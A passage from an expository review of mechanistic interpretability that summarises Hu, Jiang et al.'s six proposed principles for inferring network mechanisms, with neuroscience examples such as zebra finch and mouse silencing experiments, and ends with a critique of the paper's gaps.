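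The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to explain than networks designed to be difficult. Christiano's conjecture that explaining a phenomenon takes little more work than finding it rests on a similar assumption. The proofs do not refute the conjecture, but they mean that anyone who relies on it needs an argument about trained networks in particular.

### A proposed logic of inference

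If no automatic procedure can find the best explanation, researchers need a disciplined way to infer mechanisms from experimental results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes six principles for doing so, numbered 0 to 5 and based largely on mistakes and solutions from neuroscience.

**Principle 0** is that every result depends on how we measure, so choices such as the metric are part of the evidence.

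**Principle 1** is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a meaningful neuron should check whether the surrounding group of neurons carries the same information without it. Hu and colleagues consider sparse autoencoder features underdetermined as mechanisms because a network's activity can be divided up in other ways.

**Principle 2** is to separate information that is present from information that the network uses, as Harding's criteria for a representation also do.

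**Principle 3** is to separate whether a part matters from what it does. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits downstream. Language models can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, so the effect of an ablation reflects the response of the whole network.

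**Principle 4** is to work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement. Silencing the relevant area in one half of the brain disturbed its activity, but the activity recovered quickly afterwards. When researchers silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. The two halves are therefore partly redundant, and each can restore the other. The exclusive-or network that computes its answer twice has the same kind of redundancy.

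**Principle 5** is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and then to reconsider the unit chosen at the start. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable while the parts that carry it out change, and that separately trained autoencoders may learn different features even though the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. This would explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders, because two sets of features could be different coordinates for the same subspace, like h1 and h2 compared with u and v.

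Researchers can apply the principles in any order and return to them as needed. The paper reports no new experiments on networks, so it supports the principles only by how well they account for past errors. Most of the principles deal with missing evidence by helping researchers identify which further experiment would distinguish between two claims. Principle 5 also concerns missing standards, since it favours the level of description at which results are stable. But Hu and colleagues do not specify how stable a result has to be, or across which networks and inputs. Two teams could follow every principle but answer those questions differently, and so choose explanations at different levels.
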